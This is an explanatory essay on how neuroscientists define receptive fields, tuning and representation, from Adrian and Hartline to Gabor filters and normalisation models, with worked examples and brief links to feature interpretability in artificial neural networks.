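# Receptive fields, grandmother cells, engrams and representation in neuroscience, and what they imply for features in artificial neural networks

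## How researchers decide what a neuron responds to

Neuroscientists have long tried to explain perception and memory by recording single nerve cells and asking what makes each one active. The terms they use to describe what they find developed over about a century. A cell's *receptive field* is, roughly, the patch of skin or of the visual scene where a stimulus can change the cell's activity. Its *tuning* is how that activity varies with some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line. A *grandmother cell* would be a single neuron that stands for one person or thing. An *engram* is the lasting physical change that a memory leaves in the brain, and a *representation* is any brain activity that stands for something else. Researchers use these terms often but have never fully agreed on what they mean. People who study artificial neural networks, the software behind current AI systems,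 now ask much the same questions about those networks and face some of the same difficulties.

### Spikes and electrodes

A neuron receives signals from other cells and sends its own along a fibre as brief electrical pulses called *spikes*. In his Nobel lecture, *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres*, Adrian (1932) described how he and a colleague, Zotterman, cut down a frog muscle until it held a single sense organ, then recorded from the nerve fibre that served it. Such recordings show pulses of constant size, each lasting a few thousandths of a second. Stretching the muscle changes only how often they come, from about 10 a second at first to 50 or more as the muscle lengthens. This is why the standard measure of a neuron's activity is its *firing rate*, the number of spikes per second. Adrian found that the rate depended on both how quickly and how far the muscle was stretched, so even in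 this simple case one number combined two properties of the stimulus.

Researchers record from neurons inside the brain by lowering a microelectrode, a very fine conducting probe, into the space between cells. The tip picks up spikes from several nearby neurons at once, along with background noise from cells further away. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) describes the usual way to separate the spikes. Software filters the signal, keeps every pulse that reaches about three to five times the estimated noise level, and groups the pulses by shape, which depends on the neuron's form and its position relative to the electrode. A clearly separated group counts as one neuron, or *unit*, while a group containing spikes from several neurons that can't be told apart is called a *multi-unit*. Spikes less than 2.5 milliseconds apart are a sign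 of a multi-unit, because a neuron needs a short time to recover after each spike.

Rey and colleagues point out that neighbouring neurons in the human hippocampus, a region important for memory, fire to unrelated things. If a researcher mistakes two such cells for one, she will report a nonexistent neuron that responds to both. Cells that rarely fire are also easy to miss beside busy neighbours. Telling cells apart is still a problem in large recordings. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) used 699 multi-channel probes in 139 mice and obtained 621,733 units, of which 75,708, or about 12%, passed their strict tests for being a single neuron. Recording hardware continues to grow, and in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded from 3,072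 channels at once with two probes.

A researcher learns only about the stimuli she happens to present, no matter how many channels she records from. In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel spent about a month showing spots of light and dark to anaesthetised cats and got almost no response from cells in the visual cortex. Then, as Hubel recalled in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981), one cell went off "like a machine gun" while they were pushing a glass slide into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the slide's edge cast on the retina, not to the black dot on the slide, and it fired for a line at roughly that angle. If the slide had been round, they might have concluded that the cell was unresponsive.

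### One picture out of a hundred

Suppose a researcher is recording from one neuron in a monkey's brain. She shows the monkey 100 photographs in random order, ten times each, for one second at a time. The neuron fires about 5 times a second at rest and at about the same rate for 99 of the photographs. For the other, a picture of a lighthouse, it fires 30 times a second.

Spike counts vary from one showing of a picture to the next. If they vary as counts of independent random events do, about 96% of the showings of any other picture will give between 1 and 9 spikes, and about 96% of the lighthouse showings will give between 19 and 41. These ranges are well separated, so the effect is real. It is much less clear how she should describe it. She could use any of five verbs, each of which makes a stronger claim than the one before.

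The mildest claim is that the cell *responds to* the picture, meaning that putting picture 37 on the screen causes the cell to fire faster. Because the researcher controls the screen and randomised the order of the pictures, ten repeats are enough to establish this. They don't show which property of the picture matters. Picture 37 may have been the brightest of the hundred, the only one with a tall vertical edge, or the only one the monkey had seen before. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example about apples. An experimenter who looks for brain activity related to ripeness, but tests only a variety that turns red as it ripens, may find activity that follows colour and mistake it for activity related to ripeness.

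To say that the cell *is tuned to* lighthouses, she needs stimuli that differ in some orderly way. *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus* describes a tuning function as the response measured while the experimenter varies one property of the stimulus step by step. She could gradually tilt or shrink the tower and see whether the firing falls smoothly from a peak. She can't plot a tuning curve from a hundred assorted photographs, even if one evokes a much stronger response than the rest, because they don't vary step by step along one property.

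Saying that a cell *detects* lighthouses implies that it fires when a lighthouse is present and not when one is absent. It should fire for other lighthouses, including those in fog, seen from the air or drawn by a child, and stay at its resting rate for church towers and factory chimneys. The word also implies a standard of success, because a detector can miss its target or give a false alarm, while a cell that merely responds can do neither. But the experiment included only one lighthouse and perhaps no chimneys. The hundred pictures are also a small sample of pictures in general. Even if they were chosen at random, a response to one of them would be compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a cell that fires for about one in twenty of all pictures.

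By writing *encodes*, she implies that something reads the code. *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question* (2019) states that when neuroscientists write that neurons encode a stimulus, they mean that other parts of the brain eventually decode the activity, so that it has a causal effect. The lighthouse experiment doesn't test this. The word also has a weaker technical sense. An "encoding model" is any rule that predicts the response from the stimulus, so "encodes" in this sense means little more than "responds to". Readers often have to guess which sense an author means.

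The strongest claim is that the cell *represents* the lighthouse, meaning that its firing stands for the lighthouse as a mark on a chart does. Philosophers mostly agree that anything that represents can also misrepresent, as a chart does when it shows the lighthouse on the wrong headland. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it, so by this standard smoke does not represent fire. Philosophers disagree about what else representation requires.

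This ranking is a convenience and has no official standing, but there is some evidence that working scientists feel the difference between its two ends. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, put cases rather like the lighthouse cell to neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, 736 of whom completed the survey. In one version, an electrode records single neurons in a region that responds to faces while people look at pictures. Respondents rated six descriptions of the activity on a seven-point scale. The neuroscientists and psychologists accepted that the activity was "responding to" the stimulus, "processing" it and "carrying information" about it. On whether it was "representing" the stimulus, "identifying" it or "about" it, their average answer was that they neither agreed nor disagreed. It made little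 difference whether the activity came from one neuron or from a whole brain area. (The survey did not cover "tuned", "detects" or "encodes".)

The answers behind those averages formed a single cluster in the middle of the scale. Two camps with rival definitions would have produced a cluster at each end, so the respondents seem to have been unsure what the word "representation" requires. Yet a very large majority of them said yes when Favela and Machery asked whether cognition involves representations.

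### Predicting the response and predicting the stimulus

Specifying the direction of prediction clears up some of the confusion. An *encoding model* predicts the response from the stimulus, while a *decoding model* predicts the stimulus from the response. A cell that does well in one direction does not necessarily do well in the other, as the lighthouse cell shows.

If we ignore the scatter in the spike counts, an encoding model can perfectly predict this neuron's response, which is 30 spikes for picture 37 and 5 for any other picture. Decoding the picture from the spikes is much less accurate. Thirty spikes identify picture 37, but 5 spikes leave the other 99 pictures equally likely. On average, the decoder will name the right picture 2 times in 100, compared with 1 in 100 for blind guessing.

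Pohl and colleagues express the asymmetry with two ratios from information theory. Write *H*(*s*) for the uncertainty about the stimulus, *H*(*r*) for the variability of the response, and *I*(*s*;*r*) for the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then:

- sensitivity = *I*(*s*;*r*) / *H*(*s*), the share of the uncertainty about the stimulus that the response removes, which researchers usually estimate with a decoding model;
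- specificity = *I*(*s*;*r*) / *H*(*r*), the share of the response's variability that the stimulus explains, which they usually estimate with an encoding model.

A hundred equally likely pictures carry about 6.64 bits of uncertainty. The cell has two possible responses, one of which occurs once in a hundred showings, so its response varies by only about 0.08 bits. The picture accounts for all of that variation, so specificity is 1, but 0.08 bits is a small fraction of 6.64, so sensitivity is about 0.012. If the researcher instead asks only whether the picture was number 37, the uncertainty about the stimulus drops to the same 0.08 bits and sensitivity rises to 1. The spikes are identical in both calculations, and sensitivity changes only because the researcher has chosen a different set of possible answers for the decoder.

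Another weakness of decoding is that a decoder will use anything that correlates with the stimulus. In the experiment by Meshulam and colleagues, mice saw a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. They chose correctly about 81% of the time, so the side of the pattern and the direction of the turn usually went together, and a decoder that seems to detect the side may be detecting the turn. From the first tenth of a second after the pattern appeared, the team could decode its side in many brain regions. A second analysis, which tested neurons one at a time and compared only trials that matched in every other respect, found responses to the side in fewer regions and in just 0.5% of all the neurons. The larger result isn't necessarily wrong, because a decoder can pool weak signals across many cells that a test of single noisy neurons would miss.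 But someone who read only the decoding result would overestimate how much of the mouse brain is involved in vision.

Neither encoding models nor decoding models should be assumed, without argument, to describe what the brain does. In an experiment where pictures cause spikes, an encoding model follows the direction of causation by predicting spikes from pictures, while a decoding model works backward from spikes to pictures. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* adds that decoding need not run against causation when a movement is being decoded, because the spikes come before the movement. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) concludes that a decoder that maps activity back to the stimulus cannot be a model of the brain's own processing, in which activity leads to further activity.

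### Watching a cell and changing it

In these experiments, the researcher changes the picture and only observes the neuron. She can therefore learn that the picture affects the neuron, but not whether the neuron affects anything else.

Suppose the monkey has learned to press a lever whenever it sees the lighthouse, and the cell fires before every press. The cell's spikes may help cause the press. Or the cell may only receive a copy of signals that cause the press through other neurons, which she never recorded. Her data would look the same either way, so she has to intervene to find out which is true. She could drive the cell at 30 spikes a second while the monkey looks at a blank screen and see whether the monkey presses, or silence the cell while the monkey looks at the lighthouse and see whether it fails to press.

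The textbook example of testing whether the brain uses neurons' activity comes from MT, an area of the monkey's visual cortex where neurons respond to motion in particular directions. Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated MT neurons that shared a preferred direction, and the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. Pohl and colleagues cite this 1990 result, together with later-stage experiments and with chemical lesions of MT that impaired the perception of motion, as strong evidence that the brain uses the activity. But Meshulam and colleagues note that silencing regions with decision-related activity has sometimes changed behaviour little, which suggests that other regions are involved.

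A null result of that sort is hard to interpret. If a thousand other cells also fire for lighthouses, silencing one will change nothing, even if that cell normally contributes. Positive results also need care, because an electrode activates cells together in patterns that may never occur naturally. Still, intervention is the only one of these methods that directly tests a neuron's effect on what follows, and saying that a neuron "encodes" something, in the stronger sense, is a claim about that effect.

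### Units without electrodes

An artificial neural network also has units, which loosely resemble neurons. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a stored *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. One common function replaces negative totals with zero. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −1, the total is 5, so this function leaves it unchanged and the unit outputs 5. This output is the unit's *activation*. A *layer* is a set of units at the same stage of the calculation, and its activations form a list, with one number per unit, that the next layer takes as input. Training adjusts the weights. A researcher can read every activation exactly without having to sort spikes, run the same input again, and overwrite any activation to see how the output changes.

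Researchers who study artificial neural networks ask what their units respond to, as Hubel and Wiesel did with cells in the cat's cortex, and they call the answer a *feature*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a unit in a language model that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Manipulating the unit shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related matters. They would say that this unit corresponds to the concept of blue, and their test combines observation with intervention. Many units respond to several unrelated things, however, so researchers now mostly look for features in patterns across a layer, and they have no agreed definition of a feature. They also use decoding models, which they call *probes*. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies an old complaint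 from neuroscience to probes, that a property a researcher can decode may have no causal part in what the system does.

Perfect access to every unit in an artificial network removes the difficulties of recording with electrodes, but it doesn't settle what "responds to" and "represents" mean. How serious this problem is is debatable. Favela and Machery accept that sciences can progress without defining all their terms, as research on genes and viruses did, and they quote the philosopher Patricia Churchland's remark that to "force precision by grinding out premature definitions enlightens nobody". Adrian, for example, needed no theory of representation to count spikes. Favela and Machery worry about a later stage, when researchers argue over whether a brain area that responds to something also represents it, and no experiment can decide the matter because nobody has said what would count as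 representing it.

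## The receptive field

Physiologists have used the term "receptive field" for more than a century and have changed its meaning several times. It first meant a patch of skin, then a patch of retina, and later a mathematical filter. The meaning usually changed because someone found an effect that the existing definition did not cover. The older meanings stayed in use, so two researchers who disagree about a cell's receptive field may be talking about different things.

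### From skin to retina

A dog scratches with its hind leg when something tickles its back. In *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System*, the English physiologist Sherrington (1906) used "receptive field" for the whole area of skin from which an experimenter could trigger this reflex. The area was saddle-shaped and lay over the back and flanks. Spillmann (1999), in *From elements to perception*, credits Sherrington with the first definition of the term. Sherrington's receptive field belonged to a reflex, which involves many nerve cells, rather than to a single cell.

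Haldan Keffer Hartline, an American physiologist, applied the term to single fibres of the optic nerve in papers of 1938 and 1940, which Ratliff later reprinted in a collection. Hartline opened a frog's eye, lifted thin bundles of fibres off the retina and split them until only one fibre in the bundle was still active. He then searched the retina with a small spot of light. The fibre's receptive field was the region of retina that had to receive light for the fibre to respond. It was usually about a millimetre across, far wider than a single light-sensitive cell, so many of those cells had to be feeding signals to each ganglion cell. (Ganglion cells are the retina's output neurons, and their fibres make up the optic nerve.)

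Hartline found that a field's location was fixed, but its extent depended on the size and brightness of the spot and on how well the eye had adapted to the dark. Anyone describing a field therefore had to specify all three, though later writers often did not. He mapped one fibre's field with a bright spot a twentieth of a millimetre wide. When he dimmed the spot a hundredfold, the responsive area shrank to a small region in the middle, and at a thousandth of the original brightness the fibre did not respond to the spot anywhere.

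Another of Hartline's experiments revealed a gap in his definition. He divided a square patch of retina into 25 small squares and tested a fibre that fired only when a light went off. When he lit the squares one at a time at a fixed brightness, only two, both near the centre, produced any response, and it was a single spike. Lighting the nine central squares together produced 6 to 10 spikes, and lighting all 25 produced 18. Taken literally, the definition put the 16 border squares outside the field because none of them could make the fibre fire alone at that brightness, yet adding them roughly doubled the response.

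Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, studied the intact eyes of cats. In Hartline's frogs, a fibre gave the same type of response wherever light fell within its field, but Kuffler found that in cats the type depended on where the light fell. In one cell, a spot of light 0.2 millimetres wide at the centre of the field caused firing while it was on. The same spot half a millimetre away caused firing only after it went off, and at points in between the cell fired both times. Other cells had the reverse arrangement. Kuffler therefore divided the field into a *centre* and a *surround* with opposite effects.

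The two regions have opposite effects on the cell, so light that covers both is less effective than a spot that just fills the centre. Hubel recalled that it took him some time to see that a cell that compares its centre with its surround will respond to a scene much as before when a cloud covers the sun, even though black and white objects both reflect far less light.

Kuffler proposed enlarging the definition to include every area that has an excitatory or inhibitory effect on the cell, even if light there can't make the cell fire. This definition includes Hartline's border squares, but it makes a field's boundary harder to find, because an experimenter has to test each outlying place in combination with others. Fields also contracted when Kuffler raised the background light, and the surround's type of response tended to disappear, sometimes leaving only the centre's.

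Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) openly adopted the wider meaning in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. The field as Hartline defined it often had a ring around it where a change of light altered the cell's response but did not cause one. Lettvin and colleagues included this ring in the field, "with apologies to Dr. Hartline for the slight change in meaning". The change was more than slight, because Hartline's term covered only the places where light can drive a cell, while theirs also covered places where light only modifies the cell's response.

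They also had a more basic worry about method. A spot of light has an edge, a size and a curvature as well as a brightness, so laws found with spots "may be true and yet, in a sense, be misleading". They moved shapes and objects in front of the frog instead, and some of the fibres they found became famous as "bug detectors". With these stimuli, they could define receptive fields only approximately and could not always separate a centre from a surround.

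### Slits, edges and a wiring diagram

Signals from the retina pass through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus and then reach the primary visual cortex, or V1. Hubel and Wiesel came across a cell there that fired in response to the shadow of a slide's edge. Their later paper, *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), reported on 45 cells from 24 lightly anaesthetised cats. They watched each cell for two to nine hours.

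To map a receptive field, they shone a spot of light, often about one degree across (roughly a finger's width at arm's length), on one place for about a second, recorded the cell's response, and moved the spot. If light in a place raised the firing rate, they called that place excitatory. If light suppressed firing, or the cell fired when the light went off, they called it inhibitory. In some experiments, they drew the map directly on sheets of paper fixed to the screen in front of the cat.

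None of the cortical cells had the concentric fields typical of the retina. A common pattern was a long, narrow strip, either excitatory or inhibitory, with areas of the opposite type on either side. One cell had an inhibitory strip one degree wide and four degrees long between two excitatory areas, and a large spot covering the whole field had no effect on it. Another cell had an excitatory strip and responded only weakly to a round spot in the middle. It responded strongly to a vertical slit of light, one degree by eight, but not at all when the slit was turned horizontal.

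The map accounts for this. The upright slit fills the excitatory strip and misses the inhibitory areas beside it, while the horizontal slit covers a little of the strip and more of the inhibitory areas. So a map made entirely with spots could explain how a cell responded to lines. It was more useful than a list of effective stimuli, because a researcher could in principle use it to predict the cell's response to shapes she had never shown it.

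The method did not work for every cell. Some responded too weakly to spots for Hubel and Wiesel to map them, and others responded only to moving stimuli. Many cells preferred one direction of movement to its opposite, and the map explained this preference in only some of them. Hubel and Wiesel also warned that the measured size of a field might depend on the spot and the background light, as Hartline and Kuffler had found in the retina. Hubel and Wiesel had not studied this systematically, but two methods of stimulation with very different brightness gave similar maps.

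In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel divided V1 cells into two kinds, which Chirimuuta and Gold describe in *The Embedded Neuron, the Enactive Field?*, a philosophical study of receptive fields. A *simple cell* has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, and its response to a pattern is roughly the sum of its responses to the parts. A *complex cell* also prefers lines of a particular orientation but has no such regions. Its response is much the same wherever the light and dark parts of the pattern fall within its field, so mapping the field with spots does not reveal what the cell prefers.

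Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring diagram that would produce both kinds:

- Several geniculate cells, whose small round fields lie in a row, all connect to one cortical cell. A line of light along the row excites all of them at once, so the cortical cell has a long field and prefers lines at that angle. This is a simple cell.
- Several simple cells with the same preferred angle and overlapping fields, but with their excitatory and inhibitory regions in different places, all connect to another cell. A line at the right angle will suit at least one of them wherever it falls, so the cell they feed responds to it across the whole area. This is a complex cell.

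The diagram showed how receptive fields could combine to form other receptive fields, and it suggested that cells further along might respond to still more elaborate shapes. This scheme works only if each cell's field stays the same, since a simple cell can't have a fixed preference if the fields of the cells feeding it keep changing.

Hubel and Wiesel inferred these connections from the maps and did not trace them. Later work found that the diagram left out a good deal. Chirimuuta and Gold cite a 1998 study by Hirsch and colleagues, who recorded from inside cortical cells and found that these cells receive substantial excitation and inhibition from other cortical cells as well as input from the geniculate.

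### The field as a filter

*Computational Neuroscience* (Schwartz, 2019), a set of university lecture slides, gives two definitions of a receptive field. The classical one is a region of the visual field that a stimulus must fall on directly to produce a response. The modern one, from computer science and engineering, is a filter that captures which attributes of a stimulus produce responses. Many researchers assume the filter is linear, meaning that the effect of a whole pattern is the sum of the effects of its parts.

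The standard version is the *linear-nonlinear model*. Divide the screen into *n* small areas and write *s*₁ to *s*ₙ for how much brighter or darker each one is than the background. Each area has a weight, *k*₁ to *k*ₙ, which is positive where light excites the cell and negative where it inhibits it. The firing rate is then

*r* = *f*(*k*₁*s*₁ + *k*₂*s*₂ + … + *k*ₙ*s*ₙ),

where *f* is a simple function that turns the total into a firing rate, for example by replacing negative totals with zero. The set of weights is the filter, and it amounts to Hubel and Wiesel's map with numbers in place of the marks. A fuller version also gives weights to what was on the screen at several earlier moments, because a cell takes time to respond.

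A researcher can estimate the weights without testing each place separately. She shows a rapid series of random patterns and averages the ones that came just before each spike. The result is the *spike-triggered average*. Areas that don't influence the cell are bright before a spike as often as they are dark, so they average out to zero. Areas that excite the cell are bright before a spike more often than they are dark.

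Suppose a cell receives input from three neighbouring strips of a screen, with weights −1, 2 and −1. It fires as many spikes as the total, or none if the total is negative. Each strip is randomly bright (+1) or dark (−1), which makes eight equally common patterns. Dark–bright–dark gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 spikes. Bright–bright–dark and dark–bright–bright give 2 spikes each, and the other five patterns give none. Averaged over these eight spikes, the first strip comes to

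(4 × −1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × −1) / 8 = −0.5.

The same sum gives 1 for the middle strip and −0.5 for the third. The estimate (−0.5, 1, −0.5) has the same shape as the true filter but is half its size.

The method needs suitably random patterns. In photographs, neighbouring areas tend to be similar, so an area with no influence on the cell can show up in the average because it usually matches a neighbour that does influence it. Researchers can correct for this, though the correction is sensitive to noise.

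The spike-triggered average also fails for an ideal complex cell. Suppose the cell above and a partner with weights 1, −2 and 1 both feed a third cell, which fires whenever either of them does. The third cell gives 4 spikes to dark–bright–dark and 4 to bright–dark–bright. Every pattern produces as many spikes as the same pattern with dark and bright swapped, so the average is zero in all three strips. A researcher who relied on the average would conclude that the cell has no receptive field, even though it is quite selective. To find out what drives it, she has to look at how the patterns before spikes vary around their average.

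Models of simple cells often use a *Gabor function* as the filter. It is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped curve, so that it fades out on both sides:

*g*(*x*) = exp(−*x*² / 2σ²) × cos(2π*x*/λ + φ).

Here *x* is the distance across the stripes, λ is the width of one cycle of the wave, σ sets how quickly the wave fades, and φ shifts the wave sideways under the bell. If φ is zero and σ is half of λ, the weight is 1 at the centre, about −0.61 half a cycle to either side, and 0.14 a full cycle away. This gives an excitatory strip between two inhibitory ones, much like the second of Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Shifting φ by a quarter of a cycle puts one excitatory area next to one inhibitory area, an arrangement they also found. In two dimensions, a second bell-shaped curve limits the length of the stripes, and an angle sets their orientation.

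Chirimuuta and Gold explain what made the function attractive. A filter that covers a very small area can't measure the spacing of stripes precisely, and one that measures spacing precisely has to cover a large area. The Gabor function gives the best possible combination of the two. Dennis Gabor developed it for communications engineering in 1946, and Marcelja brought it into vision science in 1980. (Other researchers have explained the shape of these fields by the statistics of natural scenes and the advantages of keeping few cells active.)

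A model complex cell can also be built by squaring and adding the outputs of two Gabor filters that differ by a quarter of a cycle. For a striped pattern at position *p* in its cycle, the outputs are approximately proportional to cos *p* and sin *p*. Since cos² *p* + sin² *p* = 1, the sum is about the same wherever the stripes fall. The model therefore responds selectively to orientation and stripe width but not to exact position, as complex cells do.

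### Evidence against a fixed filter

If a simple cell is a fixed linear filter, adding a pattern that contributes nothing to the total can't change the cell's response to another pattern. Bonds tested this in cats in 1989. As Chirimuuta and Gold describe it, he showed cells the striped pattern that suited them best and laid a second pattern over it, at a different angle or with a different stripe width. The cells responded poorly to the second pattern, but adding it reduced their response to the first. When the added pattern differs in angle, the effect is called *cross-orientation suppression*. The natural explanation is that other cells, which do respond to the added pattern, inhibit the cell being studied, although some researchers have proposed explanations that don't require this inhibition.

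Heeger's *normalisation model* of 1992 handles this result by dividing each cell's output by the combined activity of its neighbours:

response = filter output / (constant + activity of neighbours).

With a filter output of 20, a constant of 1 and neighbouring activity of 1, the response is 20/(1 + 1) = 10. If the added pattern raises the neighbours' activity to 3 and leaves the filter output unchanged, the response falls to 20/(1 + 3) = 5. The same division explains why a cell's response levels off as contrast rises, since the top and bottom of the fraction grow together. The cell still has a fixed filter in this model, but its response also depends on its neighbours' activity.

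Many other experiments changed what lay outside the region where a stimulus could drive the cell. Spillmann, Dresp-Langley and Tseng review several in *Beyond the classical receptive field*. Kapadia and colleagues placed a faint line inside the field of a V1 cell in an alert monkey. The cell responded much more strongly when they added a high-contrast line outside the field, aligned with the first, though the outer line had no effect alone. Lamme covered the entire fields of V1 cells with a patch of short lines and found that the cells responded more when the background lines ran at a different angle from those in the patch. The difference appeared with a delay of 30 to 40 milliseconds, which suggests that signals from later visual areas may be involved.

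Zhou, Friedman and von der Heydt found perhaps the most surprising case in cells that respond to edges, mostly from V2, the next visual area. With the same edge inside the field, the cells fired more if it belonged to a figure on one side than if it belonged to a figure on the other. A map of the field alone could not predict that difference.

Part of this evidence counts against only one definition of the field. Kuffler's broader definition already included places that modify a response without causing one, so it would put the outer line in Kapadia's experiment inside the field. A linear filter with a threshold could also produce Kapadia's result if the outer line, like Hartline's border squares, added too little to make the cell fire by itself. Researchers also disagree about a field's size because they measure it differently. Chirimuuta and Gold note that mapping with small spots tends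 to give smaller fields than enlarging a striped pattern until the response stops growing.

The effects of contrast are harder to explain with a fixed filter and a threshold. In the late 1990s, several groups found that V1 fields were larger when measured with low-contrast stripes. In a fixed filter, lowering the contrast scales every part of the total by the same factor, so the most effective pattern size should stay the same. If the experimenter maps the field with spots, it should appear to shrink, as it did when Hartline dimmed his light. A cell whose field grows at low contrast must be combining its inputs differently.

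A cell's receptive field also depends on what the cell has recently been shown. Gilbert, Wiesel and others covered the centre of a cell's field with a blank patch for several minutes, and the field grew to several times its original size. It shrank back when they showed the cell effective stimuli again. Bair and Movshon found in 2004 that motion-sensitive cells in monkeys added up their input over a longer time when stripes moved slowly. This probably helps the cells pick out slow movement from noise, but a filter measured at one speed will be wrong at another.

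Two groups mapped V1 receptive fields with natural images and got long, oriented fields like those from older methods. But the choice of stimuli affects how well a model predicts responses. David, Vinje and Gallant found in 2004 that models fitted to responses to natural images predicted responses to new natural images better than models fitted to striped patterns did. For new striped patterns, the models fitted to stripes did better. A map can have roughly the right shape with either kind of stimulus and still predict badly, because the cell's response also depends on what the map leaves out. If the cells were linear filters, a model fitted with either kind of stimulus should work about equally well for both.

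Chirimuuta and Gold report that the standard Gabor model explains roughly half of the response behaviour of simple cells in anaesthetised animals. This figure came from a personal communication and leaves out complex cells and awake animals. Olshausen and Field (2005), in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?*, gave a much lower estimate, that the standard model explains around 15% of what V1 does. They multiplied the share of responses that models could predict by the share of cells that researchers had properly sampled, on the grounds that electrodes favour large, active neurons. Hubel and Wiesel had said in 1959 that their sample might have this bias. Both of Olshausen and Field's numbers were rough, so their estimate is better evidence that a lot was missing than of exactly how much.

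In the same year, Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, set a demanding test: a successful model should predict responses to any stimulus, including natural scenes. They were more hopeful, and thought that models with one or more linear fields might pass if they also included the effects of context and recent history. (Olshausen was an author of both papers, so the two views were not far apart.)

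### Whether to keep the concept

Chirimuuta and Gold set out several things that researchers could do about a field that changes with the stimulus, starting with the least radical:

- They could expand the concept, as Heeger did by adding division to a linear filter. His model explains a lot, but not the cases where stimuli outside the field strengthen a response.
- They could accept separate models for separate kinds of stimuli and tasks. Much modelling already works this way, but it leaves out why a cell changes from one situation to another.
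- They could treat natural scenes as the standard stimulus, since natural scenes are what vision has to deal with. In the worst case, this would mean repeating about forty years of experiments, and the resulting models might work only for natural scenes.
- They could model the whole circuit and treat each cell's field as something that emerges from it and changes with the input. The circuit might turn out to be just as changeable, however, because other visual areas send signals back to it.
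- They could stop assuming that each step in a theory of vision corresponds to a single neuron. The theory could then keep its simple filters even if no cell behaves like one.

They favour pursuing most of these at once, except for building separate models as a goal in itself, because anyone who understood why cells change could join the models together. Their main worry about the more radical options is generality. People wanted to know a cell's receptive field so that they could predict how the cell would respond to stimuli they had not tried. If a field holds only for the stimuli used to measure it, it may no longer count as a receptive field.

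Venturelli argued in 2021 that the main contribution of the receptive field concept was to set a *problem agenda*, a connected set of questions that organises research. Once physiologists thought of cells as having receptive fields, they could ask where each field was, how its parts were arranged, and how the fields at one stage arose from those at the stage before. These questions guided further experiments and brought neighbouring disciplines together, particularly during Hubel and Wiesel's work in the 1960s. The concept has since become less definite and less central, but on this view that does not count much against it.

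This explains how a term with a shifting definition could be so useful for so long. But it is a weaker defence of the term than it may seem, because an agenda can keep researchers busy while leading them away from things that matter. Chirimuuta and Gold point out that Kuffler had already stressed the "flexibility and fluidity" of retinal responses in 1953, and that the tidier picture came later. They doubt that research on the visual cortex would have grown as it did without that picture, but ask whether it also led people to dismiss as noise the properties that make vision work outside the laboratory.

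Recent predictive models keep part of the receptive field concept. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. One large network, shared by all the neurons, turns the video into a set of learned features. The model assigns each neuron its own location in the visual scene and its own weights on those features. The location corresponds to Hartline's fixed position on the retina, and the weights replace the single linear filter.

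The model predicted responses to new natural videos and to kinds of stimuli absent from its training, such as noise patterns and moving dots. It therefore partly achieved the generality that David and colleagues had found missing from simpler models. To find a neuron's preferred orientation or map its field, the team could present the usual test patterns to the model and measure its predicted responses, without more time with the animal. A receptive field obtained this way is measured on the model, and it holds for the patterns that the researcher chose. Carandini and colleagues had also hoped for a compact description of what each cell does, and here the new model is worse than the old ones, because nobody can read a neuron's behaviour from the weights of a large network as Hubel and Wiesel could from marks on a sheet of paper.

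## Tuning, preferred stimuli and feature detectors

Mapping everything that affects a cell takes many stimuli, so researchers usually vary one property at a time and plot the cell's average firing rate at each value. This plot is the cell's *tuning curve*, and the stimulus at its highest point is the cell's *preferred stimulus*. The property might be the angle of a line or, for a cricket neuron that senses air movement, wind direction.

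People often describe a cell by its preferred stimulus alone. A cell that fires most for vertical lines is called a "vertical cell". This label can mean that the cell responds most to vertical lines, that it detects them, or that its function is to signal them to other parts of the brain.

A tuning curve can show that a cell responds most to vertical lines, but not that the cell's function is to detect them. Most tuning curves are broad, so the cell also fires for tilted lines, and a faint vertical line can produce the same firing rate as a bright tilted one. This makes the cell a poor detector of vertical lines. A cell is also often most useful for telling apart stimuli that it doesn't prefer.

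### The slope and the peak

Suppose a cell fires 40 spikes on average when a vertical line appears, and fewer as the line tilts away from vertical by an angle θ:

*f*(θ) = 40 × exp(−θ² / (2 × 30²)).

This is a bell-shaped curve, steepest at 30° on either side of vertical. We also assume that the spike counts vary like counts of independent random events, so their standard deviation is the square root of the average count.

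The cell is poor at distinguishing a vertical line from one tilted by 6°. It fires an average of 40 spikes for the first and 39.2 for the second, but the count varies by about six from one showing to the next. Someone who saw a single count and picked the likelier line would be right between 52% and 53% of the time, barely better than chance. For lines tilted by 27° and 33°, which are also 6° apart, the averages are 26.7 and 21.8 spikes. That difference is about as large as the scatter, and the guesses would be right about 69% of the time. The cell fires much less for these lines than for vertical ones, but it separates them better because its tuning curve is flat at the peak and steep on the sides.

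The peak of the tuning curve is more useful when the stimuli are far apart. A cell that prefers vertical lines would average 40 spikes for a vertical line and 0.4 for a horizontal one, so mistakes would be extremely rare. A cell that prefers lines 30° from vertical would average 24 and 5 spikes for the same pair, so mistakes would happen occasionally.

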